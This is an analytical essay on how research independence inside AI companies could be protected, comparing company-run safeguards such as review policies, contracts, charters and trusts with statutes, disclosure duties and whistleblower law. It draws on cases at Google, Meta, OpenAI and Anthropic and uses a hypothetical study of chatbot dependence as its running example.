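# Company Safeguards or Legal Mandates: How to Protect Research Independence Inside AI Developers

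## Who decides what an AI company's researchers may publish

Companies that build AI systems employ many of the people who study how those systems affect users and society. These researchers use their employer's models and data, have signed confidentiality agreements, and usually need the employer's approval to publish a paper. Research independence is a researcher's ability to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without the employer altering or blocking them for its own interest. Some people who want to protect it would rely on safeguards that the company grants and runs itself, which the company can often change or withdraw without anyone else's consent. Others want rights and duties that someone outside the company can enforce.

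This disagreement matters more because much of the influential research happens inside the companies. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. The universities wrote about twice as many of these as the companies (795 against 383), yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for such work than any of the universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters like persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial use. The figure for the universities was only slightly higher, at 6%, so corporate reluctance can't fully explain the lack of research on these subjects. Limited access also contributes, since only the companies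 have the logs of how users talk to the models, the reports of safety incidents, the fine-tuning data (material for the further training that shapes a model's behaviour) and the results of internal tests.

Employees are best placed to notice harm, but their employers have reasons to keep quiet about it. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology firms may well detect harms more readily than firms in most industries, because their products routinely record what users do. The scientists who see those records generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, and the companies have no obligation to share what they find. Most of the evidence for suppressed research comes from leaks at social media companies, especially Meta. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that much more research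 remains hidden, which is plausible, but the amount can't be measured from leaks alone.

### The separate freedoms inside "independence"

In a hypothetical study, a researcher at an AI company follows 20,000 users of its chatbot for six months. Most come to no harm. But among those who said at the start that they were lonely and who chat for more than two hours a day, scores on a questionnaire about emotional dependence get worse, and they worsen faster when the chatbot's memory feature is on. Her draft reports this effect and the usage figures behind it, and includes a page on how the memory feature chooses what to bring up.

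For that draft to reach readers, she needs several freedoms, and a company can grant some while withholding others. She had to be free to ask the question. If a manager had steered her towards studying how chatbots help people practise languages, there would be no draft to suppress. She also needed access to the logs and the freedom to analyse them in the way she thought right. Now she needs to be free to publish the result and then discuss it with journalists, regulators and other scientists.

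Whoever chooses the threshold for statistical significance can determine whether a study reports a harm. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05), and they tighten the standard when they test many outcomes at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to Meta research on users' well-being that counted benefits at a looser 10% threshold, while a study of possible harms around the 2020 American election applied the tighter standard. In that study, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who had left the platform had a p-value of 0.015 before the correction for multiple tests and 0.076 after it, so it no longer counted as significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and outside academics had final say over methods in the election project, so the contrast doesn't prove that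 Meta pressured anyone.

The same election project is a well-documented case of researchers having some of these freedoms but not others. Facebook, now Meta, invited academics to study its platforms' political effects. Kurt Wagner (2020), a Bloomberg reporter, relayed the company's promise that they would not need its approval to publish, and they took no money from it. When the first papers appeared, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project for more than 500 hours, gave a more mixed account in an interview with Justin Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design, the interpretation and the framing, but they never held the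 raw user data. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, would not let them test newly invented changes to the platform, and guided which papers came first. The early papers covered the experiments that Meta's staff expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to finish, and Michael Wagner did not claim to know the motive. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" but judged the work trustworthy.

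Researchers tend to notice whether they are free to speak after publication only when they leave the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes one with no end date in some British contracts at Google DeepMind. Under such a term, the researcher who wrote the chatbot study could publish her numbers and still breach her contract by telling a reporter that the company ought to have acted on them.

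### From draft to publication

In pre-publication review, a company checks a paper for secrets, safety problems, errors or risks to its reputation before releasing it. Details differ between companies, but an ordinary review of the chatbot study would go roughly as follows. The researcher may have to clear the topic before starting. In 2020, Google asked its scientists to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain "sensitive topics", according to the Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Once she has a draft, she submits it internally, ideally some weeks before a conference deadline. A colleague or manager reads it for errors. Lawyers look for trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable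 steps to keep secret. The page on the memory feature may well qualify. They also look for inventions worth patenting and anything that might identify users. Security staff consider whether the paper would help someone misuse the system, and communications staff consider how it will read in a newspaper.

The reviewers then approve the draft, ask for changes, hold it or reject it. Some changes are redactions, which remove passages before publication, usually to protect confidential information. The researcher revises the draft, and the reviewers look at it again. One Google paper took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Only the approved version goes to the journal, whose referees never learn what was removed.

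Much of the control that companies have over their researchers' publications is unobjectionable. *New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* treats users' privacy, companies' trade secrets and the independence of the science as interests that any workable arrangement has to respect. In *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng recalled setting review policies himself and pulling papers he had co-authored because they weren't up to standard. Miles Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy. When he left in 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that some limits were reasonable but that for him they had "become too much".

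A company can also limit its control over publication to a written list of legitimate purposes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces an agreement between a company and an outside investigator that comes close to this. Under its publication clause, the company has 30 days to read a manuscript and require the deletion of its confidential information, plus up to 30 more if it wants to file for a patent. If the findings are negative, the company may start fixing the problem at once and have its efforts recorded in the publication. The clause gives the company no veto, but much depends on how broadly it can define "confidential".

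Review becomes suppression when the company changes or stops a paper because of what the paper found. Margaret Mitchell, then a senior scientist at Google, drew the line at refusals "on grounds that are not in line with high-quality peer review". That is a bit too strict, because no peer reviewer would object to a trade secret, yet hardly anyone thinks a company must publish one. A more workable test is whether the reviewer would have wanted the same change if the results had been flattering. Cutting the page on the memory feature would pass, since the reviewer would want it removed whatever the results. A request to drop the result about lonely users would fail. So, it appears, would a Google manager's instruction to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation software, although the manager added that the authors needn't hide the real challenges. The draft of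 that paper raised concerns about disinformation; according to Insurance Journal, the published version instead described how such systems can promote accurate information. Objections about accuracy are harder to judge. A complaint that a draft neglects recent work on safer chatbot design might be fair criticism or a pretext, and an outsider can't tell which without seeing the reviews.

Delaying a paper can have the same effect as refusing to publish it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing the Financial Times, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind described papers that management held for up to six months and others that it never released, including comparisons that made the company's Gemini models look bad. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that a paper published late may have less social impact. In AI, this loss happens quickly. If the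 company holds the dependence study for six months and releases a new chatbot in the meantime, it can truthfully say that the results concern a product it no longer sells.

### Rights, duties, reviews and protected reports

Proposals for protecting research often conflate four things that would affect the chatbot study differently. A publication right entitles a researcher or evaluator to publish findings even if the company objects. She may choose not to use it, and it doesn't give her access to data. A disclosure duty legally requires the company to publish or report certain results. The company must report the dependence effect whether or not she ever finishes the paper, but only if the effect is among the results the law lists, and the company writes the report. Depending on the law, the report may go to a regulator and not the public.

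In an outside review, people the company does not employ examine its research, models or risk claims. Some outside reviewers are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Such a reviewer might rerun the dependence analysis and catch a mistake, or find the effect independently after the company has shelved the original paper. But a reviewer without the right to publish is in much the same position as the employee. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters saw a contract barring evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

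Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish someone for reporting specified wrongdoing or danger through specified channels. In Britain, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a listed failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. Worsening dependence might count as a danger to health, though a lawyer could argue it either way. Even if it does count, the law protects only the researcher's job, and the company can still keep the paper in its files after she has made her report. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* notes that authors who uncover wrongdoing may in effect be whistleblowers, yet academic publishing assumes that authors put their names to their work, and computer science had no special process for such papers.

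### What the protection rests on

A company can promise any of this informally, or a legislature can require it, and there are several forms in between. Whistleblower protection is the exception, because it is by definition a matter of law. The table lists these forms roughly in order, from the easiest for a company to take back to the hardest.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Remedy for a breach |
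|---|---|---|---|
| Informal custom | Any manager with authority over the work | Nobody | Complaint, resignation, bad press |
| Written policy | Company management | Whichever executive or committee the policy names | Internal appeal |
| Employment contract | Company and employee together; the company alone sets its offer to new hires | The employee, in a court, tribunal or arbitration | Usually money |
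| Corporate charter or trust | Directors and shareholders, or trustees, under the amendment rules | Directors, trustees, sometimes shareholders | A change of directors, or a court order |
| Contract with an outside body | Company and outside body together | The outside body | Money, a court order, or public withdrawal |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or, where the law allows, the researcher | Fines, orders, compensation, reinstatement |

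For years, custom was the main protection for AI researchers' freedom to publish. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that big technology companies lured academics away from universities by promising that they could keep publishing. Then ChatGPT set off a commercial race, and the top firms began asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Under custom, the dependence paper comes out if the researcher's manager favours it, but a new manager who dislikes it canQuash it, and the researcher can appeal only to past practice.

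A written policy gives a researcher rules to cite when reviewers object to her study. If the policy limits reviewers to 30 days and a list of permitted objections, and they call her study inaccurate, she can appeal to the head of research and may well win, quickly and without a lawyer. But the next month, management can add her subject, chatbot dependence, to a list of restricted topics. A policy may also leave a conflicting contract in force. After the DeepMind clause came to light in autumn 2026, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, and Google dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires. Google did not change existing contracts, and the employees told reporters that they wanted theirs amended for legal certainty.

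If a researcher's employment contract gives her the right to publish, the company can't change that term without her agreement. If the company blocks her paper, she can sue. She would probably get money after a long wait, but a court is unlikely to make the company hand over the logs she needs to answer a referee's questions. In most of the United States, the company can also dismiss her without giving a reason, unless a law or contract term forbids it.

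A charter that commits the company to public benefit, or a trust with power over its board, is harder to amend than one employee's contract, but it may be less useful to her. She can write to the trustees about the dependence study, and they can press for its release, but they may weigh it against everything else the company does, and she generally can't sue if they decide not to act. The table orders these protections by how hard they are for the company to change, but an individual author might sensibly prefer a contract term to a charter.

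An outside contract gives a second institution rights over the study. Suppose a university has an agreement on the terms in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, with access to the same logs. Its team reproduces the dependence result and sends the company a manuscript. The company removes the page on the memory feature, starts work on a usage limit and has that work described in the paper, which is then published with the finding intact. If the company tries to block publication, the university can go to court or withdraw publicly. But the company can honour the whole agreement and still decline to renew it the next year. The agreement also doesn't protect the employee's own draft unless it covers staff research.

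Under a statute, the result depends on what the legislature wrote. If it created a publication right, the researcher can publish, and the company risks a penalty if it retaliates. If it created a duty to disclose serious harm to users' mental health, the company has to report the effect. A law that covers only catastrophic accidents would leave her worse off than a decent employment contract would. But a statute can override the contract she has already signed, which no private promise can do. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so Google could not lawfully use its non-disparagement clause to prevent one. The clause can still frighten people who don't know this or don't want to test it. One of the employees said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

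## The argument that whatever a company grants it can withdraw

Critics of company-run safeguards often begin by arguing that a company's permission to publish freely lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and that nobody outside can make the company honour it. Researchers know this, so they drop risky projects before a manager has to forbid them. The safeguard is therefore weakest for the findings that matter most, because the company has most reason to stop those.

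This argument is sometimes called "independence by permission", Michael Wagner's phrase for Meta's 2020 election project and the title of his 2023 article about it in the journal Science. He told Hendrix that the project was no model for later ones, and Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* attributes the same warning to people involved in it. Wagner found that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*. His complaint was that the academics had no way around a refusal, not that Meta had acted in bad faith. When one team asked for data on which users follow which, Meta said no. After Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or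 a misunderstanding.

Universities paid those academics, but an employee depends on the company for her pay as well as her data, so the argument applies to her with more force. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a critical paper ended her employment in 2020. Brown's *Ex-Google researcher* reports a talk the next year in which Gebru said she had hoped to carve out a small area of safe work inside the company. She decided this was impossible because "the moment you push a little hard, you're out", and she suspected that the people who survive leave alone whatever the company finds important.

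Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies hold, which lets them shape what everyone else knows about the technology, even at universities. It compares their position with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War, which Whittaker says served to punish dissenters. *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, a WIRED opinion essay by friends and colleagues of Gebru's, argues that however sincere a company's promises may seem, the research it funds stays tied to its revenue. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight.

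The people making this argument can accept that executives mean their promises, because circumstances may change afterwards. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in early 2026 over its advertising plans, expected the first advertisements in ChatGPT to follow the company's stated principles, but not later ones. The business was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", she said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Her concern was advertising, but a promise about research would come under the same pressure as the revenue at stake grew.

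### When a company would keep its promise

If a company looked only at money, it would compare two costs. Call D the loss it expects from publishing a finding. Call p the chance that outsiders learn it has broken its promise, and C what it would then lose through resignations, bad press and harder recruiting. Breaking the promise costs p times C on average, so the company keeps its word when

D ≤ p × C

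If p is 0.2 and C is $50 million, to use illustrative numbers, breaking the promise costs the company $10 million on average. The company would then publish the study of chatbot dependence if doing so would cost it $5 million in cancelled subscriptions, but withhold it if publication would force it to withdraw the memory feature, at a cost of $500 million. It would withhold the study in the second case even if exposure were certain, because $50 million is still far less than $500 million.

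The history that Bak-Coleman and colleagues tell fits this pattern, although they don't use the formula. Companies that discover a harm may disclose it if they can survive the cost of a remedy, such as a recall. Asbestos makers and ExxonMobil had findings for which no remedy would preserve their profits, and they kept quiet for decades. But these examples also show that the argument's conclusion is a little imprecise. D measures what a finding would cost the company, so under the model protection fails for the most expensive findings, and these can differ greatly from the ones that matter most to everyone else. A harm to thousands of users may be cheap to disclose if a software update fixes it, while an unflattering comparison with a rival's model might be very expensive and matter to few people outside the industry.

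It also treats the exposure of a broken promise as if the finding itself stayed secret. Often a leak reveals both. The company then loses D as well as C when it is caught, and the condition becomes

D ≤ p × (C + D), or D ≤ p × C / (1 − p)

With the same numbers, the most expensive finding the company would publish rises only from $10 million to $12.5 million. But if the company put p, the chance of a leak, above about 91%, it would now publish even the $500 million finding, because hiding something that will probably come out anyway saves little. A leaked draft therefore protects research much better than a news story saying that an unnamed paper is stuck in review.

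The argument depends mostly on the assumption that C stays the same however bad the finding is. If bigger cover-ups cause proportionally bigger scandals, so that C is k times D, then D cancels out of the original condition. The company keeps its promise whenever p × k is at least 1, and a $500 million finding is exactly as safe as a $5 million one. With p at 0.2, the scandal would have to cost at least five times as much as publication. The critics' argument therefore requires the cost of exposure to grow more slowly than the cost of the finding. That seems likely at the extreme, where publishing might end a whole line of business, but the critics rarely state this assumption.

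The model also omits the motives and knowledge of the people making the decision. A manager who blocks a paper may collect this year's bonus and leave a successor to deal with the scandal. Another may publish at a loss because she thinks it is right. Managers also have to know D before they can act on it. The election project's rules originally barred Meta's staff outside the research team from learning the results until shortly before publication, so the executives with the most to lose could not make the calculation in time. The partners later loosened this rule so that academics could present unpublished results at conferences after a privacy review, and Meta's researchers could then share those results inside the company.

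That project is the best example in the company's favour, and the model helps us judge how much it proves. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes how the academics settled their freedom to publish in advance, so Meta deserves some credit for taking the risk before it knew the results. But the early papers found mostly small effects on political attitudes, and Meta's leaders publicly welcomed them. Because Meta kept its promise about findings it liked, outsiders learned little about what it would do with a finding that threatened its business.

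### Whether researchers censor themselves

Self-censorship is the hardest part of the argument to test, because researchers who avoid a subject for fear of trouble leave no rejected draft behind. If a company has never blocked a paper, its staff may have complete freedom, or they may have learned to avoid certain subjects.

Gebru described something closer to selection than to fear. The people who push hard leave, the others stay, and the company's published research grows milder even if nobody who remains feels afraid. *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research* (Varma, 2026) argues instead that a company needn't punish dissent when salaries, promotions and prestige go to people who agree with it. The essay has no measurements from AI companies. Its closest evidence is a Financial Times report in which academics at British universities said that reliance on Chinese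 students' fees was encouraging self-censorship. That case suggests that depending on income someone else can cut off may quieten people without a formal ban. Some researchers may also have knowingly accepted limits on what they publish. Quartz cites academic work showing that companies can often pay researchers enough to accept such limits, in which case nobody has wronged the researcher, though the public still doesn't see the results.

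Former Meta employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer the academics' precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In the meetings he observed, he saw possible signs of this when the group discussed data access, but none when it discussed methods, on which Meta's researchers readily offered suggestions. So they may have held back only where the company had something to lose. The evidence is thin, and Wagner himself said he couldn't know. He still wanted regulations to protect researchers inside platform companies when they share data or speak frankly about how the company works.

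Companies can also prevent a finding by keeping researchers from collecting the data, which leaves them with no result to publish, leak or suppress. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees told Congress that lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality products. Meta said that any deletions of such evidence would have been to protect minors' privacy.

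Comparing companies with universities can't show how much self-censorship there is, because universities are not a clean control group. If self-censorship were common in companies and rare in universities, company researchers should avoid high-stakes subjects far more than academics do, but Strauss and colleagues found only a small gap. Whittaker would presumably answer that universities depend on the companies too. Strauss and colleagues give some support for this, noting that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval for publication. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that social media platforms hold their data exclusively, whereas academics who study other industries can often generate their own.

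The fear, whatever its extent, doesn't silence everyone. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in support of Gebru, and she told her audience that people could do a lot with a coalition even before the law protected them. She also found it easier to influence Google's policy through outside pressure, even while she worked there, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. In the model, colleagues and outsiders who protest raise C, but they can protest only when they know that something has happened.

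### How a company could bind itself

The argument goes too far if it means that no private safeguard can last, because a company can give up the power to withdraw a promise. An employment contract is the simplest way to do this, but damages for a blocked paper, even a year's salary, would hardly deter a company from suppressing a finding with $500 million at stake. A better contract would treat a draft as approved unless the company objected within 30 days on one of a few listed grounds. If it didn't, the researcher could publish, and the company would have to go to court to stop her.

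The company could still offer her money to waive that term, or put pressure on her through benefits that the contract leaves to the company's discretion. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that OpenAI had still not clarified whether employees who disparaged it might lose the chance ever to sell their shares. A union could hold the publication term on behalf of all the researchers, making it harder for the company to buy them out or frighten them one at a time. The WIRED essay put a union first among its remedies, arguing that many tech workers are difficult to replace. But the union could still trade the term away when its agreement with the company came up for renewal.

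A charter binds the directors, not just one manager. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the two, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, or a smaller stake in a large listed company. The directors owe no duty to the people the public purpose is meant to benefit. Neither the researcher who wrote the dependence study nor the lonely users in it could bring such a case. The board and a majority of shareholders can also ordinarily amend the charter.

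State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so charities have an outside enforcer that public benefit corporations lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in a restructuring that would have taken the company out of the nonprofit's control (Goldman, 2025). The following month, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring that October, after both attorneys general had obtained conditions. Attorneys general can defend a company's founding mission against its own directors, but it's hard to imagine them intervening because a company shelved one paper.

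Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the power to choose directors. The trustees could favour directors who care about research independence, but this gives them much less direct influence than the power to order a paper's release. Anthropic has also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Formal power can also be difficult to use. OpenAI's board exercised its power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but the company then rehired him and reconfigured the board (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). By then, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic had raised similarly impressive sums. Trustees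 who want to protect a finding that could cost the company money have to consider that investors can refuse to fund its next model.

The firmest private commitment would give an outside body, perhaps a university or a foundation, a contractual right to see staff research and publish it. If the company refused, the outside body could ask a court to order the release without having to prove its losses from the delay. The outside body would need funding that could survive a dispute with the company. After leaving Google, Gebru set up her own research institute with $3.7 million from five foundations, and planned to find other philanthropic support if its research antagonised one of them. Such an institute still depends on its funders' permission, but it has several funders, and they don't sell the product it studies.

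Companies do have a reason to make promises they can't take back. Michael Wagner thought that Meta's researchers worked with academics mainly to have their findings taken seriously, and a binding promise serves that purpose better than one the company can withdraw. Still, the company chooses what to promise. It can bind itself on research into accuracy and leave out emotional dependence, and no court will add the missing subject. Hitzig wanted something the company couldn't shape so freely. In DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, a reprint of her essay, she called for "not a blog post of principles, but a binding structure" to oversee the use of personal data. She cited German co-determination, under which employees of large companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, an arrangement that lasts because a statute imposes it.

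### Laws can be withdrawn too

Defenders of company safeguards can reply that a statute is only a promise by a legislature, and that it can be weakened too. Suppose a state required AI developers to publish evidence that their products cause serious psychological harm. The legislature could redefine "serious" at its next session. Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state law without creating an equivalent federal duty. Or the regulator could never bring a case. A company facing a $500 million loss would still have an interest in burying the dependence study, and so would have good reason to lobby for any of these outcomes.

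The reply is right that no protection is permanent, but a company can usually withdraw one with less warning than a legislature can. A company can change its publication policy by email and apply the new version to papers already under review. A legislature ordinarily has to introduce a bill and vote on it in public, which gives researchers and journalists time to object and may give a researcher time to publish. Repeal also doesn't usually eliminate existing claims. Britain and the United States both have general rules that preserve liabilities incurred under a statute before its repeal, unless the repealing law provides otherwise. If an employer unlawfully punishes a researcher in March and the legislature repeals the protection in June, she can normally still sue.

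Inside a company, the people who would lose money if a paper were published can cancel the promise that protects it. Lawmakers control legal protections, and they may listen to those people, perhaps too much, but they also answer to others.

The reply is strongest on non-enforcement, which requires no vote and no announcement. If only a regulator can enforce the duty to disclose, and it doesn't act, the dependence study is about as exposed as it would be under a company policy. An unenforced duty could even be worse, since outsiders may assume that a company that reports nothing has found nothing. A researcher who can bring her own claim and afford a lawyer doesn't have to wait for the regulator.

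Some arrangements fall between a company's promise and a statute. An essay in Lawfare proposes that AI regulation borrow from American finance, where bodies such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority let an industry govern itself through binding rules that the government must approve and can modify. If AI companies had such a body and it adopted a rule on publishing unwelcome findings, no single company could drop the rule, and the industry as a whole could do so only with the government's approval. The government could also weaken the rule itself.

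How long a law lasts may matter less than what happens to a company that breaks it. A fine enters the earlier formula in the same way as bad publicity. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, a $10 million fine adds $2 million to the expected cost of suppression, and the company still withholds the $500 million finding. To change that decision, the fine and the other costs of exposure would have to total $2.5 billion. A permanent statute with a small fine would therefore do little for the dependence study. While it remained in force, a statute that entitled the researcher to publish without permission would leave the company to decide only whether to retaliate.

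## The case for safeguards that the company runs itself

The study of chatbot dependence was possible because its author works for the company. She had the logs of 20,000 users, and she thought to check the memory feature because she knew the engineers who built it. A university team with an absolute right to publish might not have had the logs or thought to check the feature. People who favour company-run safeguards therefore think critics worry a great deal about whether findings are published but too little about whether anyone can make them.

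### What insiders can find out

Anthropic's societal impacts team is probably the best existing example of what defenders of company-run safeguards have in mind. It studies how people use Claude, the company's chatbot, and how that use affects them. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* reports that the team has nine members in a company of more than 2,000 employees, and that they describe their only job as investigating and publishing "inconvenient truths" about matters like mental health, jobs and elections. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, means truths that AI companies have an incentive not to publicise, according to The Verge's *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. That article found no direct counterpart to the team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors.

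The team works with material that few outsiders could gather. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a study in which nearly 81,000 users talked about their hopes and fears for AI, and an analysis of millions of interactions in which Claude acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with some autonomy. Outside researchers have had access to aggregate usage data through a pilot scheme. The company says it publishes what the team learns and uses the results to change Claude. Readers can't check whether it publishes everything, because they wouldn't know about a finding the company held back.

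Insiders can also study a model before its release, when it is easiest to change. If the dependence effect shows up in a trial version, the company can limit the memory feature before any customer uses it. Researchers who have to wait for the release can only describe the harm after it has happened.

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) tried to measure how much researchers gain from a company's resources and lose to its constraints. At leading AI conferences, papers involving a company received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for other papers. Much of that gap exists because companies hire people whose work would attract citations anywhere. To account for this, Yue studied 3,965 researchers who held company and university posts at the same time, and compared each researcher's company papers with their university papers. The company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending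 on the statistical method.

Yue's explanation is that a company's resources help with any project, while its constraints hinder only projects that don't suit the company. When the same researchers worked with their company teams, they moved towards engineering and language processing and away from problems in medicine and physics. So the result is good news for research that the company wants anyway, but the dependence study isn't that kind of research. The comparison also covers only published papers, so a paper that a company blocked can't lower the company's score.

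Defenders add that executives tell more to researchers they trust. Direct evidence is scarce, but Meta is an example of what can happen when trust breaks down. After internal research leaked in 2021, its executives centralised the teams that studied sensitive subjects. One aim was better control over who could see the material, according to The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*. Managers may be just as cautious with an outsider who has enforceable rights, since they will say less if they expect every conversation to end up in a report. Meta's researchers may have been similarly guarded with the academics on the 2020 election project. But a researcher may keep an executive's trust by never reporting awkward results, which was roughly Gebru's complaint about the people who lasted at Google.

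Internal rules can also change quickly. Suppose a badly worded policy lets lawyers treat every usage figure as confidential, which delays the dependence paper. The head of research can correct the wording in an afternoon. If a legislature made the same mistake in a statute, researchers might have to work under it for years. Anthropic used this freedom in March 2026, when it combined the societal impacts team with two others, including the one that stress-tests its models, in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, one of its founders. eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* quotes the company as saying it was also expanding the teams. Anthropic didn't need outside approval for this and wouldn't need it to cut the teams either.

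### The company's claim on the work

Andrew Ng wrote *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* after Gebru's departure from Google. He accepts that both sides have legitimate interests, since researchers may want to share their work, while the organisation that paid for it may want to keep an invention secret or patent it. Despite its title, the letter consists largely of questions. Ng asks whether researchers should be free to release anything that isn't confidential, or whether the company should have the last word, as it does in practice at many firms. He also asks whether the company shares the blame if a flawed paper appears under its name.

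Ng commits himself to one rule, which is that companies and researchers should set clear expectations beforehand and keep to them, so that nobody spends months on a paper only to learn that she can't publish it. He would also like the AI community to agree on shared rules, which might encourage individual companies to adopt balanced policies. Under Ng's rule, the researcher who wrote the dependence study would learn at the start that she may publish the results about users but not the page on how the memory feature works. She could accept those terms or take her question elsewhere. Some scientists may take a pay cut to keep the right to publish, according to earlier economic work that Yue cites.

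This rule is in tension with the praise for speed, because a policy that management can rewrite quickly doesn't give anyone clear expectations. A company could get most of the benefits of both speed and clear expectations by applying stricter rules only to projects that begin after it adopts them.

Paying for research gives a company a good reason to control the resulting inventions, but a weaker reason to control findings of harm. A ladder maker that pays an engineer for a strength test owns the report, but the people who climb the ladder still have a stake in the result, whoever paid for the test.

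Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argues from responsibility rather than ownership. After an economist left the company, complaining that its economics team was drifting into advocacy, Kwon responded in an internal message quoted in Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. He wrote that he didn't want to put hard subjects off limits, but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and should therefore build solutions as well as raise problems.

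This argument has some merit. A university economist who finds that junior clerks are losing their jobs to chatbots has largely done her work once she publishes. OpenAI sells the chatbot, so it can change the product or pay for retraining, and employers may act on what it announces. It would be odd for the company to treat publication as the end of its responsibilities.

But this is a reason to do more than publish, and it doesn't justify publishing less. If a finding has to wait until the company has a solution, the problems nobody knows how to solve will stay hidden longest. The agreement in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* works better because it lets the company start repairs at once and have the paper record them. Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) announced a new OpenAI team, reporting to Kwon, that would shape the company's policy on AI's effect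 on the labour market, among other things. Such a team may do honest research, but readers will find it hard to tell its findings from the company's positions.

### Researchers who can leave

Defenders also rely on a company's staff to hold it to its promises. Few people can do the most advanced machine learning research, and the companies compete fiercely for them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios, that the most sought-after received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the previous year's bidding. If such people resign, protest in public or refuse to work on a project, the company can't quickly replace them.

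Curi credits them with considerable influence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

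In terms of the earlier model, scarce researchers raise C, the cost of a broken promise. Suppose 25 of them would leave if the company buried the dependence study, and each would cost $30 million to replace, for a total of $750 million. Colleagues are also more likely than outsiders to hear about a blocked paper. If there is an 80% chance they find out, the company should expect to lose $600 million by burying the study, more than the $500 million it would lose by publishing. Staff pressure could therefore protect even a very expensive finding, provided 25 leading researchers would give up their jobs over it.

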